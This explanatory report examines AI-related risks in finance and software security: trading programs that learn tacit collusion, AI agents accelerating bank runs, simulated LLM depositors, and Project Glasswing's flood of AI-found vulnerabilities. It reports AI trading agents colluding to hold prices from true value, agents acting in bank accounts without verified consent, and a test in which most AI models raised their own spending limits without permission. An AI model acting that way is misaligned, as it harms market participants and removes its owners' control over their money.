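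The programs learned to hold back in two ways. One is what Dou and colleagues call a price-trigger strategy. A program trades cautiously as long as the price behaves as expected and aggressively after a suspicious move, which makes cheating unprofitable. This strategy arises when there is little random trading and many other investors ignore information about the asset's value. With a lot of random trading, a large price move would reveal little about whether anyone had cheated.

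The other way is closer to a mistake. A program tries a large trade, loses money through bad luck and permanently stops making large trades. If all the programs do this, they all trade cautiously, although none is punishing the others. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues attributed the combined effect to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity".

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the study itself denies there was one. He has a point about the word, which matters in court because competition law often depends on proof of an agreement. But the behavior harms the market whatever it is called. In the example, holding back keeps the price at $105 instead of $107, further from the true value, so everyone who relies on the price is worse informed. Adrian also warned that regulators might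 find it hard to detect collusion among agents. A trading halt would not help, because this kind of collusion causes no sudden fall in price to trigger one.

### What simulations can show

Simulations can show that something is possible and help identify its causes. Ross and colleagues replaced neutral comments with false ones and left the rest of the market unchanged, which no regulator could do on a real exchange. Hansen and Lee could read each model's stated reasons, which were consistent with its trades but may not fully reflect how it made its decisions.

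Regulators cannot use these studies to estimate how likely an AI-driven crash is. The simulated market in the misinformation test had a single asset, a true value set by the researchers and a simple rule for moving the price. In a real market, other traders might notice the agents' mistake and buy cheaply from them, which would limit the fall. But traders who had borrowed money might have to sell as well, making the fall worse. Dou and colleagues' programs learned by playing the same game repeatedly, whereas a real market may change before any program has settled on a strategy.

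The results can also go out of date quickly, since Hansen and Lee's paper appeared in September 2025 and firms now have much more capable models than any of the four it tested. Measuring r in a real market would require records of which orders came from AI agents and which models those agents used. Breeden similarly said that the question for financial stability was widening from whether firms can use models well to whether the system can observe and contain what the models do.

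### A stop for faulty models

In the same speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a further safeguard, modelled on existing trading halts, that would restrict or suspend trading everywhere if faulty AI models set off a crash. She suggested this as a subject for research, along with whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She did not propose a rule or specify what would trigger the stop, whose trading it would halt or who would operate it.

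The hardest part of designing a market-wide stop is probably choosing its trigger. Existing circuit breakers respond to falling prices whatever the cause, so another price-based stop would add little in a market that already has one. A stop aimed at faulty models would require somebody to decide within minutes that a model was at fault. Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes looking for a fault in their own software, and an outsider would have less information. In the misinformation test, the models were following false information that someone had given them, so they were not faulty in the usual sense. A trigger based on prices, or on how similar the agents' orders are, would not require a diagnosis, but measuring similarity would require regulators to know in real time which orders came from agents.

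It is also unclear whether a stop should apply to everyone or only to AI agents. Suppose investors want to sell 100,000 shares and buy 70,000, so that 30,000 lack a buyer. If agents account for 60,000 of the sales and 20,000 of the purchases, stopping them leaves 40,000 shares for sale and buyers for 50,000, and the downward pressure on the price disappears. But if agents account for 30,000 of the sales and 40,000 of the purchases, stopping them leaves 70,000 shares for sale and buyers for 30,000, so the number of shares without a buyer grows from 30,000 to 40,000. The second case is plausible because Ross and colleagues' agents steadied the market when their information was accurate. Something like it probably happened in the 2010 flash crash, when many firms' programs paused together and left sellers with few buyers.

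A market-wide stop would remove the need to tell agents and people apart, but it could still encourage agents to sell before the threshold is reached. Some blamed this "magnet effect" for the failure of China's circuit breaker. A stop would also be hard to apply outside the main exchanges. Adrian said that fast automated trading might spread to less liquid assets, and he warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Many trades in those markets are made directly between two parties, with no exchange that could halt them.

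The Bank of England has been under pressure to act sooner. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, a committee of MPs reported in January 2026 that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the UK's financial conduct regulator was exposing the public to potentially serious harm. Both institutions agreed in April to take steps. Most earlier market-wide safeguards followed a crash, so the Bank is somewhat ahead of the usual timetable even though its question about a market-wide stop remains unanswered.

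### Project Logos and the global consultation

Some of the evidence may come from Project Logos, in which the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The partners are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, and they will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). They want to find out what makes the models act alike, whether this amplifies stress, and which interventions change it.

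The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and the partners do not seem to have published results yet. The design suits some of Breeden's questions better than others. It could show whether agents tend to build up the same holdings, which would leave them all with the same assets to sell in a crisis. Because the project concerns how managers divide their money between investments, it may show less about how a stop would work during a crash lasting only minutes.

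International guidance has so far concentrated on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks and regulators from the largest economies, published draft guidance on AI for consultation on 10 June 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes 12 practices covering how a firm governs its use of AI and manages each stage of developing and using a system. These practices could well prevent another failure like Knight Capital's. They are less suited to correlated behaviour, because a firm that manages its own agents carefully may have no way of knowing that other firms' agents are about to make the same trade.

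The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 organisations and individuals that responded, including stock exchanges, banks, AI companies and campaign groups. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, generally supported the practices, particularly because they let firms adapt their existing procedures, and asked for coordination between international standard-setters. Its members would have to follow the guidance, so its preference for flexibility is unsurprising. The FSB planned to finish the report later in 2026 and said in August that it expected to publish it in the coming months.

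## Bank runs, from Silicon Valley Bank to AI agents that move deposits

A stock exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes and keep most of its customers, but a bank that stopped paying out for that long might well lose them, because people would suspect it had run out of money. Banks therefore rely on other safeguards against a rush of withdrawals, and several of these assume that the rush takes days or weeks.

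In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, withdrew $42 billion in a day. Some regulators and economists now worry that AI agents could empty a bank in minutes, although nobody has reported such a run.

### How a solvent bank can fail

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than it owes. A solvent bank can still fail, because customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, while the bank has lent most of that money to borrowers who have years to repay it.

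Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. It has $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans, so its capital, the amount left over if it repaid everyone, is $10 million. If it has to sell loans in a hurry, buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar. The bank can meet the first $20 million of withdrawals from cash, but after that it loses $20 of capital for every $80 it raises. The withdrawals that use up its capital are:

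Cash + capital × (1 − discount) ÷ discount

This comes to $60 million (20 + 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2). If customers withdraw more than that, the bank can no longer repay everyone who waited. At a 30% discount, the limit falls to about $43 million.

Bank customers have little reason to rush to withdraw their money if they expect others to leave theirs in. But if enough of them expect a run, they will try to withdraw first and so cause one. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described this problem in 1983, and it is still the standard explanation of how a run can destroy a solvent bank.

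### What the defences assume about time

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run for customers whose deposits are fully covered, however fast money can move. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a company with $10 million in its account still has $9.75 million at risk.

For large banks, regulators also set a minimum liquidity coverage ratio:

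Liquidity coverage ratio = assets the bank can easily turn into cash ÷ net outflow in a 30-day stress

The ratio must normally be at least 100%. The US version assumes, for example, that businesses withdraw 40% of many types of uninsured deposit over the 30 days, a period that should give managers and regulators time to find a lasting solution. If the same 40% leaves in one day, the bank has enough assets under the rule but has to turn them all into cash that day.

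Central banks can lend to a solvent bank so that it does not have to sell assets cheaply. A loan of $40 million would let the bank in the example meet $60 million of withdrawals with its capital intact. But the central bank must first value the collateral for the loan and secure a legal claim to it. A bank can borrow the same day if it has arranged this in advance, but may be too late if it starts during a run.

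If a bank fails anyway, US regulators prefer to close it on a Friday evening and reopen it on Monday, often under a new owner. This procedure, part of what regulators call resolution, relies on the bank lasting until Friday evening and on little money moving over the weekend.

### Two days in March 2023

SVB roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap almost as large as its capital of about $16 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, led by Fed governor Michael Barr.

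On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling $21 billion of other bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Venture capital investors told the companies they had funded to move their money. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed it on Friday morning, less than two days after the announcement, without waiting for the evening.

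SVB was badly prepared to borrow. At the end of 2022 it had only $5.3 billion of collateral in place at the Fed. This collateral would have covered about 75 minutes of Thursday's withdrawals if they had come at a steady pace over ten hours. SVB had more bonds at a custodian and at the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which also lends to banks, but could not move them to the Fed fast enough. The review found that SVB had not tested its access to Fed lending in 2022.

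Even a quick transfer might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The bonds it planned to hold to maturity had a market value of about $76 billion, less than the withdrawals it expected on Friday alone, so it would also have had to pledge a large part of its loans, which are harder to value. But the transfer could have bought time, and some customers might have changed their minds if they had seen the bank paying everyone on Friday.

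The liquidity coverage ratio did not apply to SVB because the Fed had loosened its rules for banks of its size in 2019. The review estimated that under the old rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Closing that gap would have helped, but meeting the rule would not have prepared any bank to lose more than four fifths of its deposits in two days.

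On Sunday the authorities guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, including the uninsured ones, and the Fed announced a programme to lend against certain bonds at face value rather than market value. These measures probably prevented runs on other banks. Having a weekend to agree on them helped the authorities.

### Was speed the cause?

The run on SVB was much faster than the one on Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail. Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $16.7 billion between 15 and 25 September 2008, according to its regulator, which was about 9% of its deposits. Regulators had time to find a buyer, JPMorgan Chase, and the failure cost the deposit insurance fund nothing.

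Some earlier runs were also fast. Jonathan Rose, a Federal Reserve economist, compared the runs of 2023 with older ones and pointed out that large depositors have been able to move money electronically for decades. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that relied heavily on such depositors, lost about 30% of its deposits in ten days in 1984, before smartphones and social media.

| Bank | Share of deposits withdrawn | Period | Average per day |
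|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | about 30% | 10 days | 3% |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | about 9% | 10 days | 0.9% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | about 24% | 1 day | 24% |

Rose's comparison is good evidence that phones alone don't explain how fast a run moves, since Continental's run was over three times as fast as Washington Mutual's despite older technology. But SVB's run was still about eight times as fast as Continental's. Comparing daily averages overstates the difference somewhat, because withdrawals on the worst day of a ten-day run are higher than its average.

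The type of depositor explains part of the gap. SVB's ten largest accounts together held $13.3 billion, and many of its customers shared investors and took the same advice. If a few hundred finance chiefs hear the same warning on a Thursday morning, they can start a very large run with ordinary bank transfers.

Bond losses also mattered, but they can't explain on their own why SVB failed and other banks did not. Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru estimated in 2023 that about a tenth of US banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, while only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Few banks had both large losses and a heavy reliance on uninsured deposits.

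Economists have long disagreed about whether runs bring down sound banks or mainly finish off weak ones, as Metals Mine's *What do over 3000 bank runs teach us* describes. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner studied thousands of US bank failures since 1863 in *Failing Banks*, and their evidence favours the second view. Failing banks had typically had years of growing losses and increasingly expensive funding, even before deposit insurance existed, when runs were more common. SVB fits this pattern reasonably well.

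The speed of the run determined which defences SVB could still use, but it was probably not the root cause of the bank's failure. If the same $42 billion had left over ten days, the bank would almost certainly have had time to move its collateral, and regulators might have found a buyer, as they did for Washington Mutual. SVB would still have had the losses on its bonds, and might well have failed or needed rescuing later.

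Other banks' experience that month also suggests that quick access to borrowing matters a great deal. Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner used payments data to identify runs on 22 US banks in March 2023, far more than the two that failed. The banks that survived did so mostly by borrowing rather than selling bonds.

### Barr's warning about agents

Barr returned to the subject of runs in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. He said customers used to have to make each transfer themselves, but AI agents could spot a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money on their own. Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, quotes him as saying that this could accelerate "runs that unfold in minutes" and overwhelm banks' cash management and regulators' ability to intervene. The economist Simon Johnson went further,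 telling US lawmakers at a hearing that once AI spots a weak bank, it will be "seconds, not minutes" before the deposits leave, according to Citizen Portal.

If depositors had withdrawn $42 billion from SVB in ten minutes, the bank would have lost $70 million a second. At that rate, its $5.3 billion of collateral at the Fed would have lasted 76 seconds, about the time it takes to reach a treasurer by phone.

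Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that an agent such as Meta's Muse will move consumers' money out of their banks en masse any time soon. Banks also cap many online transfers, and companies often require a second employee to approve a large payment. Most households have less than $250,000 in the bank, so an agent that took deposit insurance into account would have no good reason to move their money out of a failing bank.

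Agents acting for companies are more worrying, because companies hold most of the large uninsured balances. Company treasurers already have software that reports balances across several banks. Letting it move money when a bank's share price drops sharply would be technically easy but would require considerable trust. If many companies used the same model or warning signal, their agents could all withdraw deposits at the same time, like the correlated trading agents in the previous section.

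Interest rates could cause a slower problem, even for insured deposits. A household with $50,000 in an account paying 0.5% would earn $1,750 more a year at 4%, yet many people never switch. Banks' business depends on this friction. A bank with $10 billion of such deposits would have to pay an extra $350 million a year to match that rate. Agents that switched accounts automatically would benefit savers but make deposits a less stable way to fund long-term loans. Insurance would not prevent this, because these customers would leave for higher interest rather than for safety.

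### Agents that banks cannot verify

Barr also said that major banks have already found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts and could not verify that the agents were authentic, that the customers had consented or that the actions matched the customers' instructions. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) notes that he named no banks and gave no number of incidents. The reports establish that banks have this problem, but not how common it is or whether any customer lost money.

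A bank that refuses an unverified agent may stop a thief, but it may also keep a customer from her own money because she gave an AI assistant her password and forgot to tell the bank. Refusing agents would be riskier during a run, since customers whose agents were turned away might conclude that the bank had stopped paying withdrawals, which could help spread the panic.

### Simulated runs

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when a run is possible. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin the European Central Bank published in May, describes an experiment in which independent AI investors decided whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. A fund with very poor prospects failed whatever they did, and one with strong enough prospects could survive even if everyone left. In between, the outcome depended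 on how many investors left, as in a bank run. The researchers expect their findings to extend to banks.

The study compared two kinds of AI investors. Some used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the reward from each action and updates that estimate after every attempt. The others were language models that read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

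The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund was strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose, for example, that leaving always pays $1, while staying pays $1.10 with a probability of 95% and nothing otherwise. Staying is better, since it pays $1.045 on average. But a program that values staying at $1.10 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result will lower it to $0.99 after a single failure. It will then choose to leave, and if it never tries staying again, its estimate will remain too low. Trading programs in the study by Dou and colleagues similarly gave up large trades after a loss. Their shared caution raised their profits, whereas here it makes all the investors worse off.

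The language models never left a strong fund. In the middle range they were unpredictable, because identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs became more alike and they tended to act together. Acting together makes them more predictable but not always safer, since they may all leave. The same information made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

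The language models are probably the better guide to household deposits, because consumer assistants are built on them. But the experiment has no deposit insurance or central bank, the two defences that matter most in a real run.

A more direct test gave less reassuring results. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors who chose in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. All the depositors in each simulation used the same language model, and none were told to cause trouble. The bank could survive if they stayed, but it failed in 77% of the simulations, including every simulation with four of the seven models tested.

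This is consistent with the European result. Fu and colleagues deliberately set up the bank so that its survival depended on the depositors, which corresponds to the middle range where Anand and colleagues also found trouble. The 77% is therefore weak evidence of how often real banks would fail. The rules may also have made runs more likely, because each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing and the computer then drew the decision at random. A depositor who stated only 10% in every round would have a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point.

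Fu and colleagues also let depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before they could leave. This cut the failure rate to 26%. Having the bank pay depositors for a binding promise to stay also helped, but less. Each method worked best when many depositors committed early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. Thousands of companies would be much harder to organise than 15 software depositors, but a bank could get some of the benefit by offering accounts with a notice period.

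### Faster lending and longer hours

The most direct defense against a fast run is to have collateral at the central bank before the run starts. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has proposed that banks always have enough there to cover all their deposits and other short-term debt. In the earlier example, the central bank might agree in advance to lend 80 cents per dollar of loans. The bank could then pay out $84 million of its $90 million in deposits without selling anything. If at least $6 million of the deposits were insured and those customers stayed, the bank could pay all the others in full.

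One drawback is that a bank can't use the same assets to borrow elsewhere, which makes its ordinary funding more expensive, and it has to keep records that let the central bank value thousands of loans. The central bank would also risk lending to a bank that was already insolvent, which would let uninsured depositors withdraw all their money and leave the insurance fund with a larger loss. To keep up with agents, the central bank would have to agree on most of the terms beforehand and release the money almost automatically, with little chance to reconsider.

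Central bank lending also has to be available whenever depositors can withdraw money. FedNow, the Fed's instant payment service, works day and night, but banks cannot draw on the Fed's ordinary lending in the same way on a Saturday night. Longer lending hours would close this gap but would require more staff and automation at every bank and central bank involved.

Longer hours for large payments are a more doubtful remedy. They would let a bank receive emergency funds on a Sunday, but would also let its large depositors withdraw their money that day. Regulators would lose most of the weekend pause in payments that they used in March 2023. Extending lending hours before payment hours therefore seems wiser.

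### Wider insurance

Insurance is the only one of these defences that doesn't need to be fast, provided that depositors and their agents trust it. In May 2023, the FDIC suggested that Congress consider much higher insurance limits for the accounts businesses use for payroll and other payments. Losing those deposits would do the most damage to people who had no part in choosing the bank.

But fully insured depositors have no reason to avoid a reckless bank, and agents looking for the best interest rate would probably send it money. The fund would also need higher premiums, which banks would pass on at least partly to customers. The FDIC initially estimated the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, at about $16 billion, and recovered it through a special charge on banks. If most failing banks have been losing money for years, as Correia,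 Luck and Verner found, insurance may let them go on losing it for longer.

### Withdrawal limits

A limit on withdrawals works much like a circuit breaker, which Anand and colleagues mention as a possible response. It can also have the same magnet effect, with customers withdrawing their money before the limit applies.

Something like this happened to US money market funds, which many companies use in place of bank accounts. From 2016, certain funds could block withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors left faster as funds approached that level. The funds never blocked withdrawals, so the possibility alone seems to have made investors leave faster. In 2023, the SEC abolished the link between the 30% level and blocking withdrawals.

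A permanent limit avoids a last-minute rush because customers can't gain by withdrawing before it takes effect. Suppose a bank lets agents move at most $5,000 a day from an account unless the customer confirms a larger transfer. An agent would then need ten days to empty a $50,000 account without confirmation, about as long as the run on Washington Mutual lasted. The limit would inconvenience customers making legitimate large payments, such as a deposit on a house, and it would have to be far higher for companies, which are the most likely to withdraw their balances in a run.

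### Consent checks on agents

Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values. These checks would mainly prevent fraud and mistakes, but they would not prevent a run by agents doing what their owners wanted. CNA reports that Barr's warning about faster runs covered legitimate agents too.

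How much the checks slow a run depends on when customers give consent. If they can approve an instruction in advance, such as "move my money if the bank looks weak", their agents can act at once. If they have to approve each transfer, the run slows to the pace at which people answer their phones, which would at least return banks to roughly the conditions of 2023. Most customers would probably still approve, because a warning that their bank may be failing is more persuasive than most requests, and users of Anthropic's coding agent already approve more than nine in ten of its requests.

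Requiring consent for every transfer would also make an agent much less convenient for paying bills. A bank could ask only about large or unusual transfers, but the agent must not be able to change the limits. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits without permission on wallets from Circle, a cryptocurrency company. This is weak evidence about banks, because he gives no details of the test and banks normally keep such limits on their own systems.

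## Software vulnerabilities found faster than they can be fixed

In 2026, AI models began to find software flaws by the thousand. When reports of flaws arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, they have no emergency reserve like the central bank loans available to a bank facing a run.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do harm, such as reading customers' data. A patch is an update that fixes it. Finders and software makers have long relied on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the program's maintainer. By custom, the maintainer then has about 90 days to patch it before the finder publishes the details.

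This custom suits conditions where skilled people need a long time to find flaws. In a large project run by Anthropic, reports reached maintainers more than six times as fast as patches came out between May and November 2026. The US government has responded to the growing number of flaws with patching deadlines as short as three days. These deadlines can get the most dangerous flaws fixed first, but they don't increase the total time people have to fix flaws.

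### Where the 90 days came from

A finder who publishes a flaw immediately tells attackers about it before a patch exists. If she promises to keep it secret until a patch is ready, the maintainer can leave it unfixed for years, and someone else may find it in the meantime. Setting a deadline for publication is a compromise between the two. In Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, Katie Moussouris of HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for companies, said the aim was to limit how long an unpatched flaw leaves people exposed.

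The 90-day deadline seems to be a convention rather than the result of a calculation. Google's came from Project Zero, a team that has looked for unknown flaws in widely used software since 2014. When Evans, Hawkes and colleagues explained it in February 2015, they pointed to the deadlines other organisations used: 45 days at CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University; 90 days at Yahoo; and 120 days at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws.

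The deadline seems to have worked. Around 2014, companies took more than six months to fix some of the flaws Project Zero reported, according to Willis (2020), a member of the team. *Google updates disclosure policy after Windows, OS X zero-day controversy* (2015) gave the first results, with 154 flaws fixed, 85% of them within 90 days. Among the fixed flaws that the team had reported since 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. This second figure is inflated because only four and a half months had passed since that date, so slow repairs had hardly had time to finish and be counted. Much better evidence comes from a later count in Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*, which reported that companies had fixed over 95% of about 1,600 flaws in time.

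Project Zero found roughly one flaw a day, and many of its reports went to companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which have paid security staff. These companies had probably lacked urgency rather than people, and a deadline can create urgency. But Willis warned that if bugs appeared faster than companies could fix them, the companies would quickly fall behind and need a huge effort to catch up.

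The custom also assumes that attackers will seldom find and use the same flaw within the 90 days. That assumption was never entirely safe, since Project Zero regularly found flaws that attackers were already using. For those, its *90+30 policy* allows only seven days for a fix, plus a three-day grace period. The team also delays publishing the details of patched flaws, generally by 30 days, to give users time to install the patch. If AI lets attackers find flaws much faster, 90 days of secrecy will protect users less often, and a shorter deadline will look more attractive just as maintainers have more to fix.

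### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. It had not released the model to the public for fear of misuse. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects.

The model finds candidate flaws, which may or may not be real. For some candidates, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends others to maintainers without this check.

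By 22 May, the vulnerability reports tracked on a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) had gone to 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message from Coopersmith (2026) to an open-source security mailing list. By 2 November, they had gone to 680, according to a newer version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
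|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In May, maintainers had patched only 6% of the flaws reported to them. This figure made the backlog look worse than it was, because most of the reports were less than 90 days old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave this as one reason for the low figure and added that its count was probably too low, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the workload of people who already had too much to do.

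The same update put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws already patched. If one maintainer patches a flaw in two weeks and nine others have not started, the average is still two weeks.

By November the share of patched reports had doubled to 12%, but this figure includes many recent reports. The 1,596 reports from May or earlier are a fairer test, because all of them were at least 164 days old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share is almost certainly lower, because some patches must have been for newer reports.

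Some of the 1,596 reports may not have needed a patch. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without an outside check, and *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. But 934 of the 1,596, or 59%, would have to be duplicates or mistakes for the fixed share of the rest to match Project Zero's 95%. That seems unlikely, though it can't be ruled out because Anthropic does not give the number of duplicates. The early ratio exaggerated the backlog, but much of it remained long after the 90 days had passed.

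### Can outsiders check the figures?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of the low number of patches. He called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing details. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that the dashboard showed 88 published security advisories, while Anthropic's public list of findings showed only 27 fixed flaws.

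Anthropic's list offers a partial check. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's full description. When it later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match can show that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious. Outsiders also can't use the hashes to check the thousands of findings that are still secret.

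Outsiders therefore still have to take the totals largely on trust. Anthropic has an interest in reporting many flaws, since this makes its model look powerful. It has much less to gain from understating how many have been patched, so the low patch count is probably more trustworthy.

### A queue that moves when it is served

The outside firms' review is the easiest stage to treat as a queue, because Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace. In the 164 days between the two dashboards, the number of candidates rose by 14,947, or 91 a day. The firms reviewed 27 a day, and Anthropic sent another 13 a day directly to maintainers. The queue therefore grew by about 51 candidates a day, from roughly 20,000 to 28,400.

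Because arrivals far exceed capacity, the queue formula gives no stable waiting time. Even if Claude had found nothing more after 2 November, the firms and Anthropic would have needed almost two years to clear the queue at the same pace. This estimate is rough because the May figures covered only Mythos Preview, while the November figures included other Claude models, and many candidates are probably too minor to deserve a review.

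Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems, because maintainers already received about 21 reports a day over the same period and released about three patches a day. If the firms had worked faster, more of the flaws would have been waiting for maintainers to fix. The 680 projects also have separate queues, and a volunteer with spare time on one project usually can't fix another project's code.

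Maintainers' replies suggest growing strain. They had acknowledged 91% of reports by May but only 71% by November. The time needed to answer new reports doesn't explain the fall, because nearly all the reports counted in May were new as well.

### The burden on maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already receiving many poor reports that other people had written with AI, which had removed much of the effort that used to limit such reports.

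Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for security work. She needs an hour to check a report and four more to write a patch if the flaw is real, so she can handle one good report a week. If four worthless reports arrive with it, checking all five takes five hours and leaves her no time to write the patch.

CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two reporting programmes to such backlogs. One belonged to cURL, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs use, and the other was HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. Bounty programmes pay people who find flaws, which made sense when few people could find them. Once anyone can produce a plausible report in minutes, the reward also attracts people who submit many guesses in the hope that one is right. Ending the payments deters them but also gives careful researchers less reason to help.

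Outside review spares maintainers most of the checking. By November, the firms had confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, although this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But 63% of all reports had reached maintainers without that review. In May, the dashboard described such reports as sent at the maintainers' request, but the November version gives requests as only one of the reasons. Anthropic therefore seems to have passed some of the checking that its reviewers could not do to the maintainers, who have the least time for it.

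Slower reporting would give maintainers more time, but if attackers have similar models, they could find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue, before the maintainer knows about it. The best compromise is probably to report the most serious flaws first, with a tested patch where possible, and hold back the minor ones.

### Three days to patch

A patch protects nobody until users install it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies to install patches. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive of 10 June, is based partly on the concern that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. Agencies have 180 days to prepare, so they must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026.

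The deadline depends on four factors:

- whether outsiders can reach the affected machine over a public network
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used
- whether attackers can automate every step of an attack
- whether a successful attack gives them total rather than partial control

The directive gives agencies three days to patch a flaw if at least three of the four factors are present. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people who have to apply the directive, lists all 16 combinations of factors. Two other accounts don't match that list. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by the security company Tenable, applies the three-day deadline whenever attackers have used a flaw and can gain total control. *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* reports a two-week deadline if attackers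 can't automate the attack or can gain only partial control.

| Factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Known attacks, alone or with one other factor | 14 days |
| Public exposure with either automation or total control | 14 days |
| Public exposure alone | 60 days |
| Automation, alone or with total control | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or none | Next major system upgrade |

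If a vulnerability has been used in known attacks, can give attackers total control and involves at least one other factor, the agency must also check within the three days whether someone has already broken in. A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

An agency can extend its deadline for fixing a vulnerable server by taking the server off the public network. Suppose attackers can automate an attack on a public web server and gain total control of it, but nobody is known to have done so. The agency has three days to fix the server, or 60 if it takes the server off the public network. If the public can do without the service for a while, disconnecting the server may be much faster for an overworked team than testing and installing a patch.

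CISA's previous directive, from 2021, generally gave agencies 14 days to fix any recent flaw in the catalogue. The new directive is stricter for the most dangerous flaws and explicitly allows agencies to postpone work on the least dangerous.

### Does a shorter deadline add capacity?

Most organisations take far longer than three days to fix a flaw. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* describes the 2026 edition of a yearly study of security breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so Project Glasswing cannot have caused the decline.

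The decline seems to come from overload rather than less effort. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys. It counts each affected machine separately, so one flaw on 100 laptops counts as 100 cases. Cases involving flaws in the catalogue rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. Organisations closed more cases than ever, and the median case still took nine days.

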